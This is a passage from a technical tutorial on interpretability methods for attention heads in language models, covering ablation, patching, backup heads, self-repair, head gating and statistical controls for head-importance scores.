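Luck inflates the top scores more in some studies than in others. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), researchers copied the output of single heads from a model trained with reinforcement learning into the original model. In three model sizes, the strongest head produced 44%, 37% and 54% of the full change in an internal measure of whether the model is in "thinking" mode. On 60 responses not used to rank the heads, the figures were 44%, 37% and 56%.

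### Why the scores don't add up

Summing these percentages across heads doesn't give the effect of the set. In the toy example, replacing head E's output gave Δ = −4. Replacing head L's output alone changes its contribution from 1.5 to −1.5, so Δ = −3. The sum is −7, but replacing both outputs gives a logit difference of −2, so Δ = −4. Much of E's effect passes through L, so the sum includes that part twice.

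The sum can also be too small. If two heads supply the same signal and either one is enough, ablating one has no effect, but ablating both removes the signal.

The mathematics of attribution patching shows where the difference comes from. For two heads, to second order,

Δ_both ≈ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀ H₁₂ δ₂

The last term measures how changing one head's output alters the effect of changing the other's. It is zero if the network is linear in the two outputs and neither head feeds the other. Zhang and Wang leave out such terms because the terms don't affect the ranking of single heads, and measuring them all would take a lot of computation. A model with 1,152 heads has 662,976 pairs.

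Gradient estimates can't show whether the true effects of heads in the same layer add up. Nanda notes that the estimate for a whole attention layer is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads, but this follows from the linear approximation.

Experiments have found that ablating heads together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies how much better models predict a random block of tokens when it appears a second time. It separately ablates the five strongest induction heads, the other heads in a larger group that includes them, and the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

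In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, ablating the top ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of ablating them one at a time for one form of sycophancy, and between 1.27 and 1.48 times for two others. The study takes the higher ratios as a sign that the heads depend on each other, but a ratio above 1 can also arise without any interaction, because the study measures effects by KL divergence. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two heads shift the logits equally in the same direction and their shifts add, ablating both has four times the effect of ablating one.

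Researchers can score each head while also changing other heads. Kramár and colleagues describe a version that patches many random sets of components. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. This equals the ordinary single-component score if the components' effects add up. Otherwise, it is the component's average effect when patched together with others, which depends on how many others are patched.

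*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, scoring heads while ablating 75% of them at once. It does this because ablating heads one at a time suggested that no single head was responsible for carrying information from the image to the text. Rankings made with more than 50% of heads ablated reached the same faithfulness and completeness with fewer heads than rankings made with a smaller share ablated.

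## Why can a head that matters receive a low score?

If two heads supply the same signal, removing either one changes little, so both can get low scores even though the answer depends on them. Two heads that only work together can also get low scores if the experiment patches just one of them from the clean run into the corrupted run.

### Two gates

Suppose heads A and B both feed a later part of the model, which sets the logit difference to +3 or −3. If that part acts as an AND gate, the difference is +3 only when both heads give their clean outputs, but if it acts as an OR gate, one clean output is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two gates to show how noising and denoising can give different results.

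| Patch | Δ with an AND gate | Δ with an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A or B alone | 0 | +6 |
| Denoise both | +6 | +6 |
| Noise A or B alone | −6 | 0 |
| Noise both | −6 | −6 |

If the output needs both head A and head B (an AND gate), denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either head is enough (an OR gate), noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean. A head can therefore score low in one direction and high in the other, so researchers need to run both. A head that scores high only under noising probably works in combination with another head, while one that scores high only under denoising probably has a backup.

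A head can also score zero under both noising and denoising and still matter. Suppose the model can produce the answer with either heads A and B together or head C alone. Noising A changes nothing because C is still clean, and denoising A changes nothing because B and C are still corrupted. Only patching several heads at once reveals A's role.

In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" model from earlier, a neuron acts as an AND gate that needs both the head's copy of "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace". If random words replace both tokens, denoising the head restores nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron instead restores everything, since its stored output was computed from both clean words. A head can therefore receive a low denoising score even when a later, high-scoring component relies on it.

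*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate, in which each input makes its own contribution. It proves that noising and denoising both find every input of an ADDER gate, but only noising finds every input of an AND gate, and only denoising finds every input of an OR gate. It also proves that a set of components can match the model's performance while including only one input from each OR gate.

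### Two heads that work only together

A 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, found a pair of heads that behaves like an AND gate. The clean prompt listed four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then repeated the first three, so the model should continue with "Mango". In the corrupted prompt, the repeated part had "Mango" in place of "Orange", so the missing fruit was "Orange". The logit difference ("Mango" minus "Orange") was +9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

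| Clean output restored in layer 12 | Recovery | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 17.2% | −7.3 |
| Head 9 | 17.2% | −7.3 |
| Heads 4 and 9 | 74.8% | +4.3 |
| All 16 heads | 79.9% | +5.3 |

The separate recoveries add up to 34.4%, less than half the recovery from both heads together. Neither head alone reversed the model's preference for "Orange", but the pair did.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and read the same residual stream, so the experimenter's suggestion that one head's output becomes input for the other can't be right. The interaction must arise later, for example in a component that responds strongly only when it receives both heads' outputs. Head 4's direct contribution to any fruit's logit was at most about 0.17 in size, which also suggests that most of its effect passes through later layers.

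Ablating all 16 heads in the layer left 92.6% of the logit difference on the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt, the same ablation moved the logit difference from −10.72 to +0.08, so the model no longer preferred "Orange". The clean prompt repeats the fruits in their original order, so the model could finish it by copying the list, without working out which fruit is missing. The corrupted prompt breaks that order. If this explanation is right, copying can substitute for the layer only on the clean prompt, and the layer's ablation score depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean.

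These figures come from one pair of prompts, and the experimenter warns that the findings may be wrong. The MLP in the first layer had a recovery of about 99.5%, which the experimenter suspects is noise because the patch barely changed the logit difference. But a patch with so little effect would have a recovery near 0%. Perhaps this patch restored the identity of the changed fruit. The experimenter also reports exactly 17.2% for head 4, head 9 and the MLP in layer 12, which is odd. The gap between 34.4% and 74.8% is large, but the experiment needs repeating on more prompts.

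### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the best-known OR gate in a language model by accident in 2022. They had identified three name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, and removed all three at once to check whether they had missed any other heads that did the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again and found eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, that now wrote the right name to the output. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

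Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

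McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of a whole attention layer on 1,209 factual prompts with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

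### How much does compensation hide?

Suppose a head contributes 3.0 to the logit difference, but when a researcher ablates it, later components restore 70% of that, or 2.1. The logit difference then falls by only 0.9 (Δ = −0.9). A head that contributes 1.0 and has no backup gets Δ = −1.0, so it ranks higher despite contributing a third as much.

A loss of 0.9 is still easy to detect when most heads have effects near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore expect compensation to lower the scores of important heads but not usually to hide those heads. However, the 70% figure comes from whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt, and compensation for single heads is much less regular.

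Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text instead of a single task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. With the numbers above, this gives −0.9 − (−3.0) = 2.1.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later heads of every model family tested, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed almost none. On others, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no single correction factor can convert the drop measured after ablation into the head's contribution.

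Some of the compensation comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If D is the change in the head's direct contribution, and no later head or MLP responds, then

Δ = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D

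For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δ = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other head compensates for its removal.

The same formula applies to the logit difference, which is usually much smaller than the logit. If the difference is 3, the 2% change adds back only 0.06. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

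Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers, though elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair. They treat the number as a rough indication. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed.

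### Was the contribution ever there?

Compensation can also come from a later component that was already canceling part of the head's contribution. Ablating the head also removes that cancellation. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to small numbers of neurons in late MLPs, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

A head that contributes 3.0 can have a measured loss of 0.9 in either of these cases:

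| | Intact model | After ablating the head |
|---|---|---|
| A backup steps in | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 0 + 2.1 = 2.1 |
| A canceling neuron stops | 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If a backup compensates for the ablated head, the score of −0.9 understates the head's contribution, which is the full 3.0 in the intact model. If a neuron cancels part of the head's output, the head and the neuron together add only 0.9, and the ablation score correctly measures that net effect. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

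In the indirect-object task, two kinds of heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are promoting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Other heads had little or no negative effect before the ablation and began to support the correct name after it.

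### Finding the backups

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant head when researchers ablate heads one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, S:

score of head u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

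If ablating a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the name movers are removed, its score is the difference, 0.7. If ablating it changes the output by 0.5 both times, its score is 0, however important the head is. These numbers measure the change in the whole output distribution, so computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In runs on GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results, as we'd expect from an OR gate.

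Gong and colleagues then checked how well different methods rank the eight backups above the other 133 candidates. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.67 |
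| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |

The result depended on which heads they removed. When they removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage, the last method scored only 0.40. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied a lot.

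The method finds backups only for a set of heads that the researcher already knows. It also did worse where nobody had labeled the backups in advance. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with measured compensation in 12 tests on four groups of heads. The correlation was positive in 11 tests, but the average was only 0.12.

### Heads that push against the right answer

Some heads lower the logit difference, so ablating them raises it. A researcher who keeps only the heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference will discard these heads, and the remaining set may look more complete than it is.

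Suppose the helpful heads contribute 5.0 to the logit difference and the harmful ones −2.0, for a total of 3.0. A set of helpful heads that contribute 3.0, with no harmful heads, matches the model's logit difference exactly, although it lacks 40% of the helpful contribution. A set with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones reaches 167% of the model's logit difference. Adding the harmful heads to either set makes it a more complete account of the model but lowers its logit difference.

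Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence partly helps because it penalizes a set for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

It isn't clear why such heads exist. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

Heads with negative scores also appear outside the indirect-object task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) averaged each head's output over prompts for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted this average into prompts that didn't convey the task, for instance because the example answers were shuffled. This made the correct answer more likely for most of the top-scoring heads, but less likely for some heads.

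They also summed the average outputs of 20 heads and inserted the result into the residual stream. Accuracy often fell below the model's accuracy without intervention when they used the 20 heads with the most negative scores, but didn't change when they used the heads with scores closest to zero. The negative scores therefore seem to reflect a real effect and not just random variation around zero. However, these results don't show that the heads harm performance on ordinary prompts, where the rest of the model also has the task information.

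### Learning a gate for every head at once

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attach an adjustable gate to every head and fit all the gates together, rather than removing heads one at a time. Each gate is a number G between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output z before the projection W_O. The head works normally when G is 1 and is ablated when G is 0. The model's weights stay fixed, so even a model with 8 billion parameters has only about a thousand numbers to fit, which takes minutes.

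The method needs a dataset of prompts x with target answers y, but no contrastive pairs. It looks for the gates that minimize

L(G) = − Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The left-hand sum rewards gates that make the correct answers likely. The right-hand sum runs over all heads. In it, σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, capped so that it can't dominate. Because σ⁻¹ increases with G, a positive λ pushes every gate gently towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them all towards 0.

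Without this push, a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that point twice, once with a positive λ (giving G⁺) and once with a negative λ (giving G⁻). Only heads that don't affect the task should follow the push in both directions.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected result of ablation |
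|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

Nam and colleagues tested the classes by starting from the G⁺ gates and switching heads on and off in order of score. The right answer became less likely without the facilitating heads and more likely without the interfering ones, while the irrelevant heads made almost no difference.

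The fit has to keep both heads when the output needs both (an AND gate). If either head is enough (an OR gate), the push towards 0 can close one of them but not both, and chance may decide which. The head left open then counts as facilitating and the closed one as irrelevant, and repeating the fit with another random seed can swap the labels.

Labels changed a great deal between seeds. The table shows the share of heads in Llama 3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 in all ten fits, and the share that did so in at least one.

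| Task | Facilitating in all fits | Facilitating in any fit | Interfering in all fits | Interfering in any fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Math | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On the syntax task, 68.5% and 59.2% add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads had both labels at some point. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This fits what we know about backup heads. However, some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure, and the percentages in the "any fit" columns can rise but not fall as more fits are added.

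A contrastive variant looks for heads that one version of a task needs and another doesn't. It fits a single set of gates to keep performance on one dataset while destroying it on the other:

L_contrastive = L(retain) − L(forget)

As printed, the two λ terms cancel, so the actual fit presumably includes the push towards 0 only once.

Nam and colleagues applied this to six word tasks in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One version of each task gave ten examples, and the other gave a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When they fitted the gates to keep the ten-example version, accuracy on forming plurals fell only from 98% to 92% with ten examples, but from 98% to 0% with the instruction. When they fitted the gates to keep the instruction version, accuracy with ten examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with the instruction also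 fell, from 98% to 21%. The two versions therefore seem to rely on partly separate heads, and how separate they are depends on the task.

Causal Head Gating addresses the problem that single-head scores miss heads that can substitute for each other, but it needs several fits and doesn't show which head can replace which. Closing a gate also amounts to zero ablation, so it can put the model in a state it never enters by itself. The gates also don't show what a head computes. Nam and colleagues recommend combining them with patching on contrastive pairs, which can test a specific hypothesis about a head the gates have identified.

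## Which controls separate a head's own effect from general damage?

Removing a head can make the right answer less likely even if the head does nothing specific to the task, because the model may need that head for every kind of text. Huang used GPT-2 small and a simple copying task to examine how well ablation can distinguish this general damage from a task-specific effect.

Each copying prompt lists four random words and repeats the first three, as in "apple chair river stone. apple chair river", so the next word should be "stone". Huang generated 200 such prompts and, before measuring any head, split them into a discovery set of 100 for choosing heads and a held-out set of 100 for testing them. Huang then set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word.

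### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a layer's numbers during a run and changes them. The code that Huang audited had its hook after the output projection W_O. By then, the layer has already added up the contributions of its 12 heads in one vector, y, of 768 numbers. Since each head's z has 64 numbers and 12 × 64 = 768, it is tempting to cut y into 12 slices and treat each slice as one head's output. Let P_h be the operation that keeps slice h of y and sets everything else to zero. The two hooks then remove different things:

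- Before W_O: W_O^h z^h
- After W_O: P_h y = P_h W_O¹ z¹ + … + P_h W_O¹² z¹²

The misplaced hook removes one twelfth of the entries in every head's contribution, so eleven twelfths of the entries in head h's own contribution remain. Slice h also has no special connection to head h. If we renumbered the heads in a layer and moved each block of W_O along with its head, y would stay exactly the same. Every score from the misplaced hook would therefore stay the same, although the head numbers would now refer to different heads.

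On the discovery set, the scores from the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five heads out of 144 would share none about 84% of the time, so the list from the misplaced hook looks no better than a random one. On DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and again the lists didn't overlap.

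A misplaced hook is easy to miss because it still changes the model's output and so produces plausible scores. Huang's code therefore first checks that the hook changes only the chosen head's slice of the input to W_O, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Patching needs the same check, because a patch after W_O would copy a mixture of heads.

### When accuracy can't move

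Huang also needed a task unrelated to copying and used addition problems such as "Q: 7+12=". GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition problems.

Huang scored heads by log-probability, which can register losses of confidence that accuracy misses. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and at 99.5% it can stay the same when the model becomes less confident in the right word. In the copying task, the right word's average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Losing 0.41 nats would reduce that to about 29%, and the right word could still rank first.

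General damage can also look specific to copying because the copying answers start with a higher log-probability and can drop further. A model that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would score −10.8 on a one-token answer. The correct sums started at −7.44, or a probability of about 0.06%, so damage that reduced the model to uniform guessing would lower their log-probability by only 3.4 nats, compared with about 10 for copying.

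### Comparing the chosen heads with other heads

The five heads whose removal hurt copying most on the discovery set were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out set, ablating one of them changed the log-probability of the right word by −0.412 on average. (Huang subtracts in the opposite order, so the signs here are reversed.)

Huang compared this with two kinds of control, drawing 1,000 sets of each. Each random set contained any five of the 144 heads, and the average Δ was −0.029. Each layer-matched set contained three other heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, and the average was −0.051. Layer-matched sets are the fairer comparison if removing early heads tends to do more damage than removing later ones.

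All these figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang never removed the five heads together, so the results don't show how much the group matters or whether other heads can replace it.

To calculate a p-value, Huang counted the control sets that did at least as much damage as the chosen heads. If k of B control sets did,

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the chosen set were no different from the B control sets, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 sets. The chance that at most k of the controls match or beat it would then be (k + 1)/(B + 1). None of the 1,000 control sets matched or beat it, so the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, which is the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

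The more obvious formula, k/B, would have given zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this formula produces too many false positives. With 20 control sets and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant if at most one control set matches it. Under the null hypothesis, that happens in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. The problem grows with more tests. If 144 useless heads were each tested against 20 controls, about seven would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

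Huang's p-value of 0.001 mainly confirms that the ranking of heads is stable. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). The top five heads of a stable ranking will have a larger effect than nearly any other five, even if all the effects are tiny. The difference between −0.412 and −0.029 is better evidence that these heads matter to the model.

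### Why the test needs fresh examples

Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, and each score was just noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five heads with the largest losses would still average a loss of about 0.11 nats on the prompts used to pick them, but about zero on new prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this reuse of data circular analysis, or "double dipping".

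The stable ranking in Huang's experiment suggests that luck played only a small part in the choice of heads, but Huang could only learn this by measuring the heads again on the second half of the prompts. Huang always took the top five, so there was no need for a third set of prompts like the one Gandikota and colleagues used to decide how many heads to keep. But Huang split the prompts only one way, so we don't know whether another split would have selected the same five.

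### How many control sets are enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 control sets are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048, but this holds only for a single test.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, selected by how much attention each head paid to the relevant part of an image. For the two strongest sets, they drew 250 control sets of random heads from the same layers. They needed at least 239 because, with 12 tests, the strongest result must have a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as significant. Stopping the selected heads from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 and 0.13. Stopping the random heads changed it by 0.002 or less on average.

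Most random heads do little on any task, so a head that the model needs for everything will also have a larger effect than they do. Kadir and Sonntag therefore tested other sets of heads meant to cause general damage, including whole layers, heads that attend mostly to text, and random groups of 200 or 400 heads. None of these lowered the score by more than 0.025. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random heads alone, because it also rules out the explanation that removing enough of the model's attention to the image would hurt any answer.

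In another test, they forced heads to attend to one of the four pictures in a grid. They scored each set of heads by how much more likely the right answer was when the heads attended to the right picture than to a wrong one. Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84. With only one random set as a control, as in two earlier studies they discuss, the same heads could look excellent or useless depending on which set was drawn. None of the 12 chosen sets clearly beat its controls, though a small trial that forced attention less strongly suggested that several might.

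### Comparing copying with another task

Huang compares copying with addition, an unrelated task, to test whether the five heads matter more for copying. The specificity score is the heads' Δ on copying minus their Δ on addition, so a more negative score means the effect is more specific to copying. The addition figures in the table can be calculated from the copying Δ and the specificity score.

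| Mean Δ in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads, copying | −0.412 | −0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | −0.029 | −0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | −0.051 | −0.054 |
| Chosen heads, addition | −0.273 | −0.094 |
| Chosen heads, specificity | −0.139 | −0.492 |
| Random heads, specificity | −0.011 | −0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the chosen heads damaged addition two thirds as much as copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets were at least as specific to copying, which gives the p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting its result either way. In that run, ablating the chosen heads again damaged copying far more than either kind of control did, but their specificity score shrank to −0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that these heads have a real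 effect on copying, but that there's no reliable evidence the effect is specific to copying.

In DistilGPT2, ablating the five chosen heads damaged copying about six times as much as addition, and no random set of heads was as specific. Three of the five were in the first layer, so an early head's effect isn't necessarily general.

Addition is a poor comparison for either model, since neither got a single sum right. There may be no addition mechanism to damage, and the loss may only reflect how strongly the model expects a number. The uneven floors are also a problem, but they should make general damage look more specific to copying, so they probably don't explain the weak result in GPT-2. Huang also compared the chosen heads' specificity only with that of random heads from all layers. A layer-matched comparison would show whether the chosen heads are more specific than other early heads.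 A second task that the model performs about as well as copying would help even more.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* gives a clearer example of a specific effect, using example sums that are one too high. Ablating six heads cut the share of answers that were one too high from 86% to zero and restored ordinary addition, while ablating control heads changed little. General damage might stop the model from following the examples, but is unlikely to make the model perfect at ordinary addition.

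### What contrastive pairs could add

Four of Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers. The three in layer 0 can't be induction heads, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, but they may still help with copying. Head 0.10, for example, is a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit, and it might also signal the repeated words here. Other early heads may do basic processing that the model needs for any text.

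Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes everything a head contributes. Huang used no contrastive pairs and doesn't claim to know what the heads compute. Two kinds of pair could help:

- Change "stone" to "glass" in the list, so that the answer changes from "stone" to "glass". Patching could then trace the word that the model copies.
- Change the last word of the prompt from "river" to "apple", so that the answer changes from "stone" to "chair". This could trace how the model finds the place to copy from.

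With either kind of pair, most of a head's general processing would not affect its score. A first-layer head might still get a high score at the changed word only because it passes on information about that word. Patching one position at a time would show this.

### Two kinds of head that are easy to confuse

A task can seem to depend on one kind of head when it really depends on another kind that behaves similarly. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for this problem in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

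Earlier research had credited this ability to induction heads. Other researchers had credited it to function-vector heads, whose average output over a task's prompts can make the model perform that task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both kinds of behavior:

- For the induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens twice. They measured how much a head attended, from each repeated token, to the one that had followed it the first time.
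- For the function-vector score, they inserted the head's average output on intact prompts into prompts with shuffled example answers, much as Davidson and colleagues did, and measured how much this helped the right answer.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Yet the top heads on one score were usually at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. A researcher who ablates many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

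Yin and Steinhardt first ablated 1–20% of the heads in order of each score, replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more still. They then repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of the other kind:

| Heads removed | Heads spared | Effect on accuracy in larger models |
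|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads |
| Function-vector heads | Top induction heads | A large drop |

"Larger" here means more than a billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, so that they didn't test heads on the tasks used to select them. Each prompt contained ten examples.

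The result also depended on the output measure. Earlier studies had often measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three further models. Two of these, which had gained layers during training or used the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

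The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on the right answer in prompts with examples, which is close to what the experiment tests, but selected induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The function-vector ablation also spares only the top 2% of induction heads, so many of the heads it ablates still have fairly high induction scores. The experiment is good evidence that most induction heads aren't needed for learning from examples, but weaker evidence that induction-like behavior plays no part in it.

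Treating function-vector heads as one group when comparing them with random heads can also hide their effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied such heads in three Pythia models, each on two families of labeling tasks. Each contrastive pair asked the same question but used examples that followed different rules. These pairs separated "writers", which support the answer the rule requires, from "cancellers", which oppose it.

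On 500 new prompts per setting, ablating the writers always weakened the model's preference for the right answer, and ablating the cancellers always strengthened it. In one setting, ablating the eight writers gave a Δ of −0.25 nats, ablating the six cancellers gave +0.29, and ablating all 14 gave 0.00. Comparing the whole group with random heads would therefore have suggested that it was irrelevant. Ablating the cancellers in that setting also raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, though the model started barely above the 50% expected by chance with two possible answers.

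### Low-scoring heads from the same layer

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a different control in Llama 3 70B. Their task was the ABA and ABB word patterns that Wessel later used, with two examples per prompt. They patched between contrastive prompts and identified heads that turn words into abstract roles, heads that predict the next role, and heads that retrieve the word for that role.

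They then ablated the heads of each kind cumulatively, starting with the highest score, on 20 prompts that they hadn't used for scoring. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head from the same layer in place of each of these heads. Ablating the high-scoring heads soon reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. In the control, this happened only once they had ablated almost every head in the model.

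This control rules out the number of heads and their layers as explanations. But the lowest-scoring heads are a weaker baseline than random ones, and they may include heads that oppose the right answer, whose removal would help the model. The experiment also doesn't include a second task, so it can't show that the high-scoring heads matter only for abstract patterns.

Yang and colleagues also found that the scores of the heads that predict the next role correlated at 0.82 with function-vector scores, but only at 0.13 with induction scores. Wessel tested the link with function vectors in Gemma 2-2B by adding one to prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. A random vector of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so a disturbance of that size doesn't help by itself.

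Wessel then ablated two groups of heads while the vector was in place. Without the nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. Without the seven heads that carry the rule, accuracy fell to 65% on ABA but stayed at 89% on ABB. The second ablation is a useful control for the first on ABB, because the model lost seven heads of a related kind and still answered just as well.

### A checklist for head ablations

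1. Check that the hook changes only one head's output, before W_O.
2. Use a continuous measure, and choose tasks on which the model is neither near 0% nor near 100%.
3. Choose the heads on one set of examples and test them on another.
4. Compare them with many sets of other heads from the same layers, and calculate the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1).
5. Measure the same heads on an unrelated task that the model can do.
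6. If another kind of head has similar scores, ablate each kind while sparing the other.
7. Patch the remaining heads on contrastive pairs to find out what information they carry.

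## Can a large score still give the wrong account of what a head does?

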